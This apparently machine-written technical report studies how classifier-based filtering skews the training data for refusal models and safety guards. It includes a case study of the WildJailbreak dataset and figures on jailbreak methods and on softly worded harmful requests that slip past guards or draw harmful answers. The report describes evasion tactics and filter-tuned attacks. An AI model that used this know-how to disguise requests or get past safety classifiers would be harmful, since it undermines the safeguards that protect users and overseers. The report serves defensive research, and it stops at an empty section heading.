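# Selection effects when a classifier filters adversarial training examples

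## How a filter changes the mix of harmful prompts

Developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests by collecting prompts, the messages a user might type, and pairing harmful ones with refusals and harmless ones with useful answers. Many also train a guard, a separate classifier that flags harmful requests or answers once the product is running, on similar prompts labeled harmful or safe. In adversarial training, developers pick or write inputs because they make the current model fail. In all these cases, developers have to choose which prompts to include, and they often start with an existing classifier's scores. That classifier's weaknesses may then become gaps in the new training data.

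Teams use a classifier because harmful prompts are scarce. The safety classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026) learned from about 11,000 samples, with 1.2 harmless ones for every harmful one. Real traffic looks nothing like that. In the early 2020s Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI and threatening hate in 0.017%. At the second rate, a team reading at random would go through nearly 600,000 prompts to collect a hundred examples. A newer figure, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. (Those messages mostly call for care and not for refusal, but they are just as hard to find.)

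Markov and colleagues found that only 3.4% of random samples from production traffic belonged in any undesired category, compared with about 40% of samples chosen with the help of the current model's scores. The same labelling budget therefore yielded roughly twelve times as many useful examples, which is a strong reason to use a classifier.

### Scores and thresholds

This kind of classifier gives each prompt a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for prompts that look more harmful. Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule as a function that equals 1 when the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise.

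A filter is a classifier plus a threshold, used to decide which prompts become training examples. The pool is all the candidate prompts, the kept set is those that pass the filter, and the discards are those it removes. A guard can also serve as a filter.

Two rates describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but can't reduce either. When harmful prompts are rare, false positives can outnumber true positives. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 500 of a million messages (0.05%) are relevant, a classifier that caught all 500 with a false positive rate of 1% would also flag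 almost 10,000 others.

So teams tend to start by setting the false positive rate they will accept. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared current guards this way, giving each the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe items. Their own guard, Iris, caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the runner-up caught 66.1%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, caught 46.6%, although it had almost matched Iris on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Its scores, like those of other reasoning models, cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to remove the excess false positives also misses many real violations.

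### Borderline requests and disguised requests

A recall of 78.6% leaves open which fifth of the harmful requests got away, and for training that matters more than the figure itself.

Some of these prompts will be borderline, meaning that careful judges applying the same policy may disagree about them because the policy doesn't clearly settle the case. A novelist's question about how a fictional poisoner escapes suspicion might be borderline, depending on how much detail it asks for. Others will be disguised, meaning that their wording hides the fact that they break the policy, though judges who understood them would agree that they do.

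Harm is separate from explicitness, which Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, defines as how directly a prompt's wording states its aim, whatever the aim is. "How do I kill a Python process" is explicit but harmless, and a harmful request can be worded softly. If most of the harmful examples a classifier trained on were blunt, it learns to treat bluntness as a sign of harm. Consistent with this, Karne found that guards flag the same requests less often as the wording softens. Some dataset builders now try to counter this. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), AI agents wrote matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests under a brief never to "announce the crime". The pipeline then filtered out any pair whose harmful half contained a giveaway such as "hack", "steal" or "illegal", which shifted the mix toward softer wording.

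In the ideal case the two kinds of request also score differently. A borderline request scores near the threshold because the classifier has evidence on both sides, while a disguised request can score near zero, like an ordinary question about cooking. Several standard techniques depend on the scores in the middle. In active learning, the current model helps choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. Its best-known form, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples with scores in the middle, where the model is least certain. This works well for finding borderline requests, but it will miss a disguised request that scores 0.02.

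Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, scores every prompt. The cascade accepts the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends the remaining prompts to a larger language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the larger model produced fewer errors than using either component alone, at a small fraction of the larger model's cost. However, the larger model never sees a harmful prompt that the probe confidently scores as safe.

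A real guard's confidence can differ widely from its accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards and found that several, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On prompts produced by jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 34.9 points on average. With a guard like that, a borderline request may score far from the middle, and a confident "safe" is weak evidence of safety. These guards are old now, but the bunched scores that Ovalle and colleagues saw in 2026 reasoning models suggest that the problem persists.

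### The arithmetic of the kept set

Suppose that harmful prompts come in several types. Type *k* makes up a share $p_k$ of the harmful prompts in the pool, and the filter flags it with recall $r_k$. Its share of the harmful prompts in the kept set is then

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\, r_k}{\sum_j p_j\, r_j}$$

The denominator is the overall recall, so filtering multiplies each type's share of the mix by the ratio of its own recall to the overall recall. If the filter catches half of every type, the kept set is half as large but the mix stays the same, because the mix changes only when recall differs between types.

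In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts, 1,000 are harmful, including borderline prompts that a majority of judges would call harmful. The team keeps only the prompts that the classifier flags.

| Type | In the pool | Flagged | Kept | Discarded | Share of harmful prompts, pool | Share of harmful prompts, kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 700 | 95% | 665 | 35 | 70% | 85.8% |
| Borderline | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 20% | 12.9% |
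| Disguised | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 | 10% | 1.3% |
| All harmful | 1,000 | 77.5% | 775 | 225 | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 8,910 | | |

Filtering reduces the share of disguised requests from 10% to 1.3%. The resulting training set has 66 blunt requests for each disguised one, compared with seven in the unfiltered pool.

This is awkward in practice because the kept set looks healthy. Nine in ten of its 865 prompts are harmful, and overall recall is 77.5%, close to Iris's recall with a looser limit on false positives. The discards look fine as well. Only 225 of the 9,135 are harmful, so the elusion rate (the share of discards that are harmful) is 2.5%. Someone reading the discards at random would find a disguised request about once in every hundred prompts.

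These numbers are made up, and the result depends mostly on the 10% recall on disguised requests. If that recall were 60%, disguised requests would make up 7.3% of the kept set, which would worry few teams. Typical gaps in recall shift the mix only moderately. At a single threshold, Iris caught 61.1% of harmful requests about chemical weapons and 76.4% of those about illegal activities, so a pool split evenly between the two would become 44% chemical weapons and 56% illegal activities after filtering. To nearly eliminate a type, the filter has to miss nearly all of it while catching most of the rest. Whether real classifiers perform that badly on disguised requests is an empirical question.

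There is already evidence that selected prompts can misrepresent traffic, though it comes from evaluation rather than training. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after OpenAI released a new model. One forecast used production prompts that had caused failures before. The other replayed a uniform sample of real conversations with the new model. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the uniform sample predicted the right direction 92% of the time, while the hand-picked failures did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Those failures were real and worth fixing, but they were not representative of what users send.

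### What reweighting can repair

A filter that looks only at the prompt changes how often each kind of prompt appears, but not the correct label of any prompt. If six judges in ten would call a borderline request harmful, six in ten still would after filtering. Statisticians call this covariate shift ("covariate" means an input), and *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits the idea to Shimodaira in 2000. If *x* is the prompt, *y* is its correct label and *s* = 1 means "kept", the condition given in *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) is Pr(*s* | *x*, *y*) = Pr(*s* | *x*), which means that once the prompt is known, the label has no further influence on whether the filter keeps it.

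Under that condition there is a neat correction. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, derive it from Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr_{\text{pool}}(x,y) = \frac{\Pr(s=1)}{\Pr(s=1 \mid x)}\;\Pr_{\text{kept}}(x,y)$$

A team can recover the pool's distribution from the kept set by giving each kept prompt a weight proportional to one over its probability of being kept. During training, an error on a prompt with weight 10 then counts ten times as much as the same error on a prompt with weight 1. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which covers the same problem in medical data, explains that an example that was unlikely to be selected has to represent all the similar ones that were left out.

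If the filter in the invented pool kept prompts at random, with a 95% chance for each blunt prompt, 50% for each borderline one and 10% for each disguised one, the weights would be about 1.05, 2 and 10. The ten surviving disguised prompts would count as a hundred, and the weighted mix would match the original 70, 20 and 10%.

Weighting the prompts would restore the original mix but make estimates less reliable, because if ten prompts each count tenfold, so does any quirk in them. A common measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 775 harmful prompts, it is about 468. Stronger selection increases the loss, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the errors can become excessively large.

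But a filter with a hard threshold τ keeps every prompt that scores above τ and drops every prompt that scores below it, so a prompt's probability of being kept is either 1 or 0. Cortes and colleagues state that their formula assumes every point has a non-zero chance of selection. For a dropped prompt, the weight would be one divided by zero, and the filtered data contains no copy of the prompt to apply it to.

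It is tempting to get around this by estimating the odds for whole groups. Ten disguised prompts out of a hundred survived, so give each a weight of 10. The totals come out right, yet the ten survivors are no random draw from the hundred. They are the ones that the classifier could recognise, which probably makes them the most thinly disguised of the lot. Counting them ten times teaches the model ten times over about disguises that the old classifier already saw through. (The team would also have to know how many disguised prompts the pool contained, and it filtered the pool to avoid reading it.)

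The solution is to make selection partly random. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this daily at Pinterest to measure how much violating content people see, and a training pipeline could use the same design unchanged. Each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its number of views times the sum of its risk score and a small constant. Risky items are drawn more often, so the labelling effort is concentrated where violations are likely. The constant keeps every item's chance above zero, even if the classifier rates the item as harmless. Dividing each drawn item's contribution by its chance of being drawn removes the bias from oversampling risky items, and a poor risk model mostly makes the estimate noisier rather than biased.

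### What becomes of the discards

How much harm a filter does depends heavily on what the team does with the prompts it removes.

A filter can drop harmful examples that its classifier fails to recognise. *The Safety Reminder* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, provides a small example. The researchers had a weakly safeguarded model answer jailbreak prompts, and because it sometimes refused, they used Llama Guard 3 to keep only the samples with harmful answers, which left 227. This removed the refusals, along with any harmful answers that Llama Guard 3 failed to recognise. The filter also read the answers, so selection did not depend on the prompt alone. Dropping examples in this way skews the mix but doesn't change the labels of those that remain. Without the dropped examples, researchers also can't measure the skew. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study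 of psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, labelled only the responses that its classifiers had flagged, and notes that it therefore can't estimate recall or how common the risks are.

The team could also label the discards safe without reading them, which is worse. In the invented pool, this adds 9,135 "safe" examples, 225 of them wrong. That is an error rate of only 2.5% overall, but the rate is much higher for disguised requests, of which ninety are marked safe and ten harmful. The new model therefore has little practice refusing disguised requests and is also trained to answer them, with nine examples of answering for every one of refusing. The old classifier's threshold splits the borderline requests evenly, with 100 marked harmful and 100 marked safe. This is no longer covariate shift, because the recorded label now depends on the filter. Reweighting would change how much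 the wrong labels count but would not correct them.

The third possibility is to send discarded examples to a person, who can correct the labels. Reading all 9,135 would defeat the purpose of the filter, so people review only a selection, and the method of selection matters again. The mental health study *Beyond Simulations* (2026) selected conversations for human review in two ways. Two psychologists reviewed sessions that a language model had flagged and the safety classifier had not, which recovers cases the classifier misses but the language model catches. Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random regardless of any flag, and only this kind of sample can reveal cases that both systems miss.

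A team can also keep every example. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, an automatic label check flagged 5.26% of the finished pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. A filter would have removed these pairs, but they stayed in the dataset with their flags recorded in the metadata.

### When the worry would be unfounded

These effects shrink if the threshold is low enough. Suppose a looser setting on the invented pool flags 99% of blunt requests, 95% of borderline ones and 90% of disguised ones, along with 10% of harmless prompts. Disguised requests then make up 9.2% of the harmful prompts kept, almost the same share as in the pool. The kept set also includes 900 harmless prompts, nearly half the total, so someone has to label the set properly before training, which may be worth the effort.

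*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage guard at Anthropic. The first stage, which uses little compute, flags the vast majority of the company's internal red-team examples (attacks written by testers). It sends about 10% of traffic to a stronger second classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag leads only to a closer check, never directly to a refusal. A training filter can tolerate them too if its flagged examples go to human labellers. However, the team can verify high recall only on attacks it already has. If a classifier scores disguised requests close to zero, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 will not recover them.

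A lopsided kept set could also be good enough if a model that learns to refuse blunt requests goes on to refuse the same requests in disguise. This is plausible because a large language model often recognizes what a roundabout request is after, and training on blunt examples might tie refusal to the meaning rather than the vocabulary. However, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts carried over poorly to long ones, and that jailbreaks remained a problem even for their improved designs, though a probe is much smaller than a chat model. A fair test needs disguised requests that never went through the filter; otherwise the test set will be missing the same kinds of requests as the training set. In Karne's test of a guard, training on harmful requests in their original wording raised recall on softly worded ones, but adding softened versions to the training raised it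 much more.

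## WildJailbreak: prompts kept because classifiers flagged them

WildJailbreak is a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts, paired with suitable answers, for teaching chat models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and three universities released it with *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Most of its harmful prompts are disguised. At nearly every step, classifiers decided what went into the dataset, and the paper documents those steps in enough detail to check for the kind of skew that the invented pool had.

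### Mining the chat logs

The researchers built the dataset with a method called WildTeaming. They first searched conversations between real people and chatbots for tactics, meaning ways of rewording a harmful request so that a model answers it. They then had language models apply those tactics to new harmful requests.

The researchers took single-turn conversations (one prompt, one answer) from two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept those that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. They then gave each remaining prompt to Tulu2-7B, a chat model with light safety training, and kept the prompt only if Llama Guard classified the model's answer as harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts.

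The Tulu2 step sensibly favours disguised prompts, because a prompt that even a lightly trained model refuses is probably blunt and has no tactic worth collecting. Other teams have gone further and kept only prompts that a classifier missed. But the Tulu2 step could only keep disguised prompts that had already passed the filter based on OpenAI's tool.

The researchers acknowledge this weakness in a footnote, writing that the tool "sometimes fails to flag nuanced and hard-to-detect unsafe user prompts", so they accepted a conversation if the tool flagged either the prompt or the response. This helps because a disguise mostly covers the request. A useful answer to a roundabout request usually still has to contain the harmful material more or less in the open, where a classifier can recognise it. But this works only if the chatbot complied. When it refused, the response was harmless, so a disguised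 prompt that the tool had missed dropped out.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much this recovers by running the same tool on 1,725 prompts and answers that people had labelled. The tool's F1 was 6.8% on disguised prompts, 16.3% on direct ones and 14.7% on the answers to disguised prompts. Unless most of its flags were false alarms, these figures imply that it caught about 4% of the harmful disguised prompts and about 8% of the harmful answers to them, so reading the answers roughly doubled the share caught.

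Part of that shortfall arises because the tool labels toxicity, while the test also covers misinformation, privacy and copyright. The same gap affects the mining, since conversations about subjects the tool doesn't cover were unlikely to be flagged. Sexual role play is among the dominant tactics in the mined collection, both because users often ask for it and because the tool is designed to detect it.

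None of the mined prompts went into WildJailbreak, which limits the damage from filtering. The researchers read about 200 of them to define 35 tactics. GPT-4 then found 105,438 instances of tactics in the full set, and clustering reduced these to 5,688 distinct tactics. A tactic enters this collection if even one conversation using it passes the filters. If fifty people used a tactic and the filters kept one conversation in ten, the chance that at least one got through is over 99%.

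However, the researchers built the training set from only the 500 most common clusters, and they counted how common each one was after filtering. A tactic that hides requests well from OpenAI's tool would look rarer than it is and could fall outside the 500. Sampling could therefore bring back the skew that the collection mostly avoided.

### The two pruners

GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests across 13 risk categories. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, then rewrote them using two to seven tactics per rewrite. Rewriting can go wrong in two ways, and the researchers built a filter for each, which they call a pruner.

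The off-topic pruner removes rewrites that no longer ask for the same thing as the original prompt. It uses a model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pruner keeps a rewrite if the model gives a probability of at least 0.9 that the rewrite does not contradict the original.

The low-risk pruner uses a harmfulness classifier to remove rewritten prompts that appear low-risk. The researchers remove them because a rewrite may "overly conceal the harmful intent" of the original, so that it no longer draws the harmful answer.

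Each rewritten harmful prompt keeps the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the original. If rewriting turns a request for malware into a vague question about computers, and that example stays in the training data, the new model learns to refuse the vague question.

But a prompt can score low either because it is no longer harmful or because the classifier failed to detect the harm. Adversarial training needs the harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and the score alone can't distinguish them from the harmless ones. Later experiments, covered in the next section, found that softly worded requests do draw harmful answers.

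### What the ablation measured

The researchers tested the pruners by switching them off one at a time while attacking Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with 41 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Pruning | Requests with a successful attack | Queries per success | Score for several distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 3.64 | 83.4 |
| Off-topic only | 95.1% | 2.95 | 83.9 |
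| Low-risk only | 95.1% | 2.62 | 85.9 |
| Both | 95.1% | 2.46 | 86.8 |

The last column averages how often 30 attempts produced at least one, two, three, four and five distinct successful attacks. The first column had little room to rise, since 95.1% is 39 of 41 requests.

The query counts are more informative. If pruned rewrites were never sent to Vicuna, and so didn't count as queries, about 27% of rewrites worked without pruning (1 in 3.64), compared with 38% of those that passed the low-risk pruner (1 in 2.62). Low-scoring rewrites therefore failed more often than the rest, as the researchers expected.

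These figures don't show how many working disguises the pruner discarded. It might have removed 28% of the rewrites, none of which worked. Or it might have removed half of them, of which one in six worked, and so discarded nearly a third of all the working disguises. The paper's account of how the dataset was built gives the number of rewrites kept but not the number of candidates. The ablation suggests that the low-risk pruner removed at least about a quarter of the rewrites for these requests, because removing fewer would not have saved that many queries, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only 41 requests.

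An appendix contains weak evidence that pruning made the successful attacks less diverse. With the low-risk pruner alone, their average similarity rose from 0.714 to 0.731, and the number of distinct tactics fell from 30 to 27. But with both pruners the attacks used 31 tactics, so the difference may well be noise.

The larger limitation is that the ablation measures how efficiently an attack works. An attacker needs a prompt that succeeds within a few tries, and losing a third of the workable ones barely affects the attacker because the language model can always write more. A training set needs variety, including the kinds of disguise that the current classifier misses. The researchers did not test whether pruning makes the training set worse, which would require training one model on pruned rewrites and another on unpruned ones, then testing both on prompts that never went through the pruner.

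The researchers trained models with and without other parts of the data, and the results show why losing disguised prompts could matter. They started from Llama 2 7B and trained it on a mix of 200,000 WildJailbreak examples and 300,000 general ones.

| Safety data added | Attack success, disguised requests | Attack success, direct requests | Refusals of harmless prompts styled like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
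| None | 71.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Direct prompts only | 57.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Disguised-style prompts only | 2.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only, both styles | 0.2% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Training on direct prompts almost eliminated successful direct requests but barely helped with disguised ones. This suggests that direct examples alone don't teach a model to handle disguised requests, at least not a small model from 2024.

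The 1.7% in the bottom row needs some care because the researchers made the disguised test prompts with the same method as the training prompts and put them through the same two pruners, which left about 12,000. They then kept 2,000 that had each succeeded against at least one of several weak models. Disguises that fool the pruner's classifier are therefore missing from both the test and the training data. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, the fully trained model's attack success rate was 14.0%. The pruner did not filter that collection, which may explain part of the gap, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

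### One classifier on both halves

The researchers trained their own classifier for the low-risk pruner after seeing "systematic filtering errors" from existing ones such as Llama Guard. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,786 harmful and 7,486 harmless prompts, drawn from real user requests, published safety datasets and machine-written prompts that disguise their requests.

For most labels, the researchers ran GPT-4 four times with different instructions and kept a prompt only if all four runs agreed. This is a good way to get clean labels, but it removes many borderline prompts. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on few contested cases before using it to decide such cases.

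The researchers tested the classifier on 3,091 prompts with human labels. It was right on 90% of the direct prompts and 81% of the disguised ones, so its error rate nearly doubled on the kind of prompt the pruner is meant to judge. These accuracy figures don't separate missed harm from false alarms. They may also overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers dropped prompts on which no two annotators agreed.

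The same classifier then filtered three of the dataset's four parts:

| Part | Prompts | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | Removed prompts that it scored as harmless |
| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | No filtering described |
| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | Removed prompts that it scored as low risk |
| Harmless, in the style of a jailbreak | 78,706 | Kept only prompts that it scored as low risk |

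The last part of WildJailbreak is meant to keep a model from learning to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak. GPT-4 and Mixtral created its prompts by rewriting harmless questions with the same jailbreak tactics. The researchers worried that some rewrites might have accidentally become harmful, which would be serious because the dataset pairs each of these prompts with a helpful answer.

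Each use of the classifier makes sense on its own, but together they remove few examples with extreme scores and many near the threshold, where borderline requests tend to fall. Suppose the classifier's score is an accurate probability of harm and the threshold is 0.5. Of the rewrites that score 0.95, one in twenty is harmless, and the filter drops it. Just above 0.5, almost half are harmless, and the filter drops those. Just below 0.5, almost half are harmful, and the filter drops those too.

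The filter also removes every rewrite on which the classifier and the intended label disagree, so the classifier agrees with the label of each of the 161,000 or so prompts that remain in the two rewritten parts. A new model could fit all of these prompts by reproducing the old classifier's judgements, and training on them would not correct the errors it copied.

At least the researchers did not relabel the discarded prompts as safe, so the new model is not trained to answer the disguised requests that the filter removed.

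Rao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with WildTeaming's, handled this problem differently. They used WildTeaming to make disguised prompts for their own guard, WildGuard, and had GPT-4 label the examples that they paired with model responses. When GPT-4's label differed from the intended one, they moved the example to the other category instead of discarding it. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's judgement of prompt harm on 92% of a sample of 500. This approach keeps more borderline examples, but it relies on GPT-4 to label the cases it is most likely to mislabel.

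### How many known jailbreaks do filters catch?

This would matter little if classifiers recognised nearly every disguise. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, offer the best evidence that they might. They disguised 417 harmful requests with published jailbreak methods and measured how often six content filters flagged them. The table shows the share of prompts that three of the filters flagged when the target was Vicuna-7B. The third filter, o3, is a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

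| Attack | OpenAI's moderation tool | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvPrompter | 73% | 93% | 98% |
| DeepInception | 73% | 87% | 99% |
| TAP | 64% | 84% | 98% |
| PAIR | 61% | 82% | 92% |
| AutoDAN | 50% | 76% | 99% |
| DrAttack | 49% | 59% | 97% |
| ReNeLLM | 41% | 86% | 97% |
| CodeChameleon | 2% | 35% | 97% |

These rates are far higher than the 10% assumed for disguised requests in the invented pool. If a pool contained equal numbers of the nine attacks, each would make up 11.1% of it. Filtering with o3 would keep every share within a percentage point of that. Llama Guard would noticeably reduce CodeChameleon's share, to 5.0%. Only OpenAI's tool would nearly eliminate an attack, reducing CodeChameleon's share to 0.4%.

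A strong filter is also affordable for this purpose. Xin and colleagues found that o3 cost just under one cent per example, so checking a dataset of WildJailbreak's size would cost about $2,500. Each check took seven seconds, which would hardly matter when preparing training data, though it would annoy a user waiting for a response.

For published jailbreaks and a good recent filter, the fear that the filter will miss attacks is mostly unfounded. But the study doesn't justify the same conclusion about WildJailbreak's pruner, a 7B classifier from 2024. Its broadest finding is that nearly every attack can be detected by at least one of the six filters, whereas a team that uses a single filter catches only what that filter detects. One of the six, PromptGuard, also achieved near-perfect detection only by flagging everything, including 100% of ordinary harmless prompts.

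The prompts also differ in how natural they sound. Many published attacks leave obvious traces, and Xin and colleagues conclude that attacks without a natural-sounding disguise are easy to defeat. WildTeaming's rewrites read more like ordinary requests, and guards of that period did much worse on them. Rao and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to block both prompts to a chat model and its answers, then tested the system on WildJailbreak's disguised test prompts. Attack success fell from 79.8% to 53.1%, so about two thirds of the successful attacks still got through, although those prompts had already passed a filter that removed the ones that looked least harmful.

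The study by Xin and colleagues is also relevant to the reason for pruning. With Mistral-7B as the target, Llama Guard missed 13 of every 100 TAP prompts, and 12 of those 13 still drew a harmful answer. OpenAI's tool missed 29, of which 28 succeeded. The prompts Llama Guard missed were only slightly less likely to work than those it flagged, with success rates of 92% and 99%. Mistral-7B answered almost everything, though, so this is weak evidence about better-defended models.

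The main tests used attacks that nobody had tuned against the filters. Xin and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in 2025, and for the ACL 2026 version they added a small experiment in which TAP kept searching until the answer also got past OpenAI's tool. With the tool in place, TAP's success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it reached with no filter. A filter's high detection rate on known jailbreaks is therefore a poor predictor of how it will treat jailbreaks designed to evade it, which are the ones a developer would most want in the training set.

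### Later models and guards

The first models trained on WildJailbreak were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 versions of Tulu 2 from the original experiments. Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with one of them.

WildGuard was trained on a sister dataset of about 87,000 items, many of them prompts rewritten with WildTeaming. When the machine-written disguised prompts were left out, its F1 on disguised test prompts fell from 85.5% to 77.1%, so the prompts that remained after filtering were useful.

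The same training set includes 1,888 prompts from real chats, of which OpenAI's moderation tool labelled half harmful and half harmless. If the tool missed a disguised harmful request, that request can enter the training data labelled "harmless", which is worse than leaving it out. These prompts make up about 2% of the data, and on balance they helped, since removing them lowered WildGuard's F1 on a benchmark of real user prompts by 10.3 points.

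More recent projects have used WildJailbreak as a test. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, compares models on its disguised prompts and uses WildGuard to decide whether each answer is a refusal. Scores on the harmful prompts ranged from 12.6% to 99.6%, and the model with 99.6% handled only 5.7% of the harmless ones correctly, because it refused nearly everything. The prompts are still hard, but the pruner's classifier helped select them, and WildGuard was trained on prompts made by the same method. It would therefore be difficult to tell from these scores whether WildTeaming lost a type of disguise in 2024.

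*AprielGuard* (2025) compared guard classifiers on WildJailbreak and found F1 scores from 0.01 to 0.96. A pruner built from one of the lowest-scoring guards would have discarded almost all of the harmful prompts now in the dataset.

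## The same request in three wordings: what guards flag and what training on each teaches

A low score from WildTeaming's pruner could mean that a rewrite was no longer harmful or that it had only lost its harmful vocabulary. Telling these apart requires comparing different wordings of the same request. In September 2026, Karne put each of 647 harmful requests into three wordings and measured which versions a chat model answers and which ones guards flag.

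### Building the three versions

The requests come from the public benchmarks Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The indirect version of a request implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. Karne kept each original request unchanged as the version it matched and had Claude Opus 5 write the other two. Two language models then scored the explicitness of every version from 1 to 10 and checked that it still asked for the same thing. A set of three passed only if both models confirmed that the intent was the same and the average score rose by at least two points from indirect to direct and again from direct to blunt.

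Of the 647 originals, 335 were blunt, 298 direct and 14 indirect. A team that built its pool from these benchmarks would therefore have almost no indirect requests, even before filtering.

Two people checked a hundred of the sets. They judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases, and identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They often swapped the direct and blunt versions, so the contrast between indirect and the other two is much more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

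The comparison doesn't isolate explicitness, because indirect versions are also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens against 20 for direct ones. Language models wrote nearly all of the indirect versions, every request is in English, and none is part of a longer conversation. Karne also had to drop 67 of the 714 requests in the starting set. Claude refused to rewrite 29 of those, mostly biological, so the study lost some of its most sensitive material.

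Another objection is that the people and models checking intent saw the versions side by side, while a guard sees only one. A careful judge who read some of the indirect versions alone might consider them borderline rather than disguised, because an innocent person could plausibly have written them. The best evidence on this point is the answers those versions received.

### What the model answered and what the guards flagged

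Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a version as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the help requested. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

It refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these (86%), two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful as a reply to the original wording. The two human annotators read 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful. So even if an innocent user could have meant something else by the softer wording, the model usually gave the harmful material that the blunt wording asked for. Qwen3-32B, a second chat model, was more permissive and answered 482 of the indirect versions.

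Karne then ran four guards on the same prompts, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The guards were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons over a written policy before classifying each prompt.

The first three columns of figures below are Karne's. The last two are this report's calculations, which assume that a team uses the guard to filter a pool with equal numbers of all three versions. The fourth column of figures applies the kept-mix formula from the opening section.

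| Guard | Flags indirect | Flags direct | Flags blunt | Indirect share of harmful prompts kept | Share of harmful prompts kept that Gemma answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | | | | 33% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 18% | 10% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 22% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 28% | 16% |

In the opening section's hypothetical pool, the filter catches 10% of disguised requests, which looked pessimistic compared with the rates for published jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3's rate here is close to that, at 15%, and it took only a politer wording to get it that low, without any search for a clever attack.

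For adversarial training, the last column matters more than the one before it. About one harmful prompt in five makes Gemma fail in the unfiltered pool, and filtering with Llama Guard 3 would cut that to about one in 27. Even among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 flags 26% of those that Gemma refuses but only 4% of those that Gemma answers, which are the more useful ones for training.

The gap between the best and worst guard is large enough that whether there is a problem could depend on the choice of filter. With gpt-oss-safeguard the mix stays fairly close to even, but partly because it also misses a quarter of the blunt requests. Its scores are so close to 1 that numerical noise affects some of its classifications, so Karne had to run it three times and take a majority vote.

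A pool split into equal thirds is also artificial. In the benchmarks, about 2% of requests are indirect. With that mix, roughly 0.4% of the requests left after filtering with Llama Guard 3 would be indirect.

### Looser thresholds and second guards

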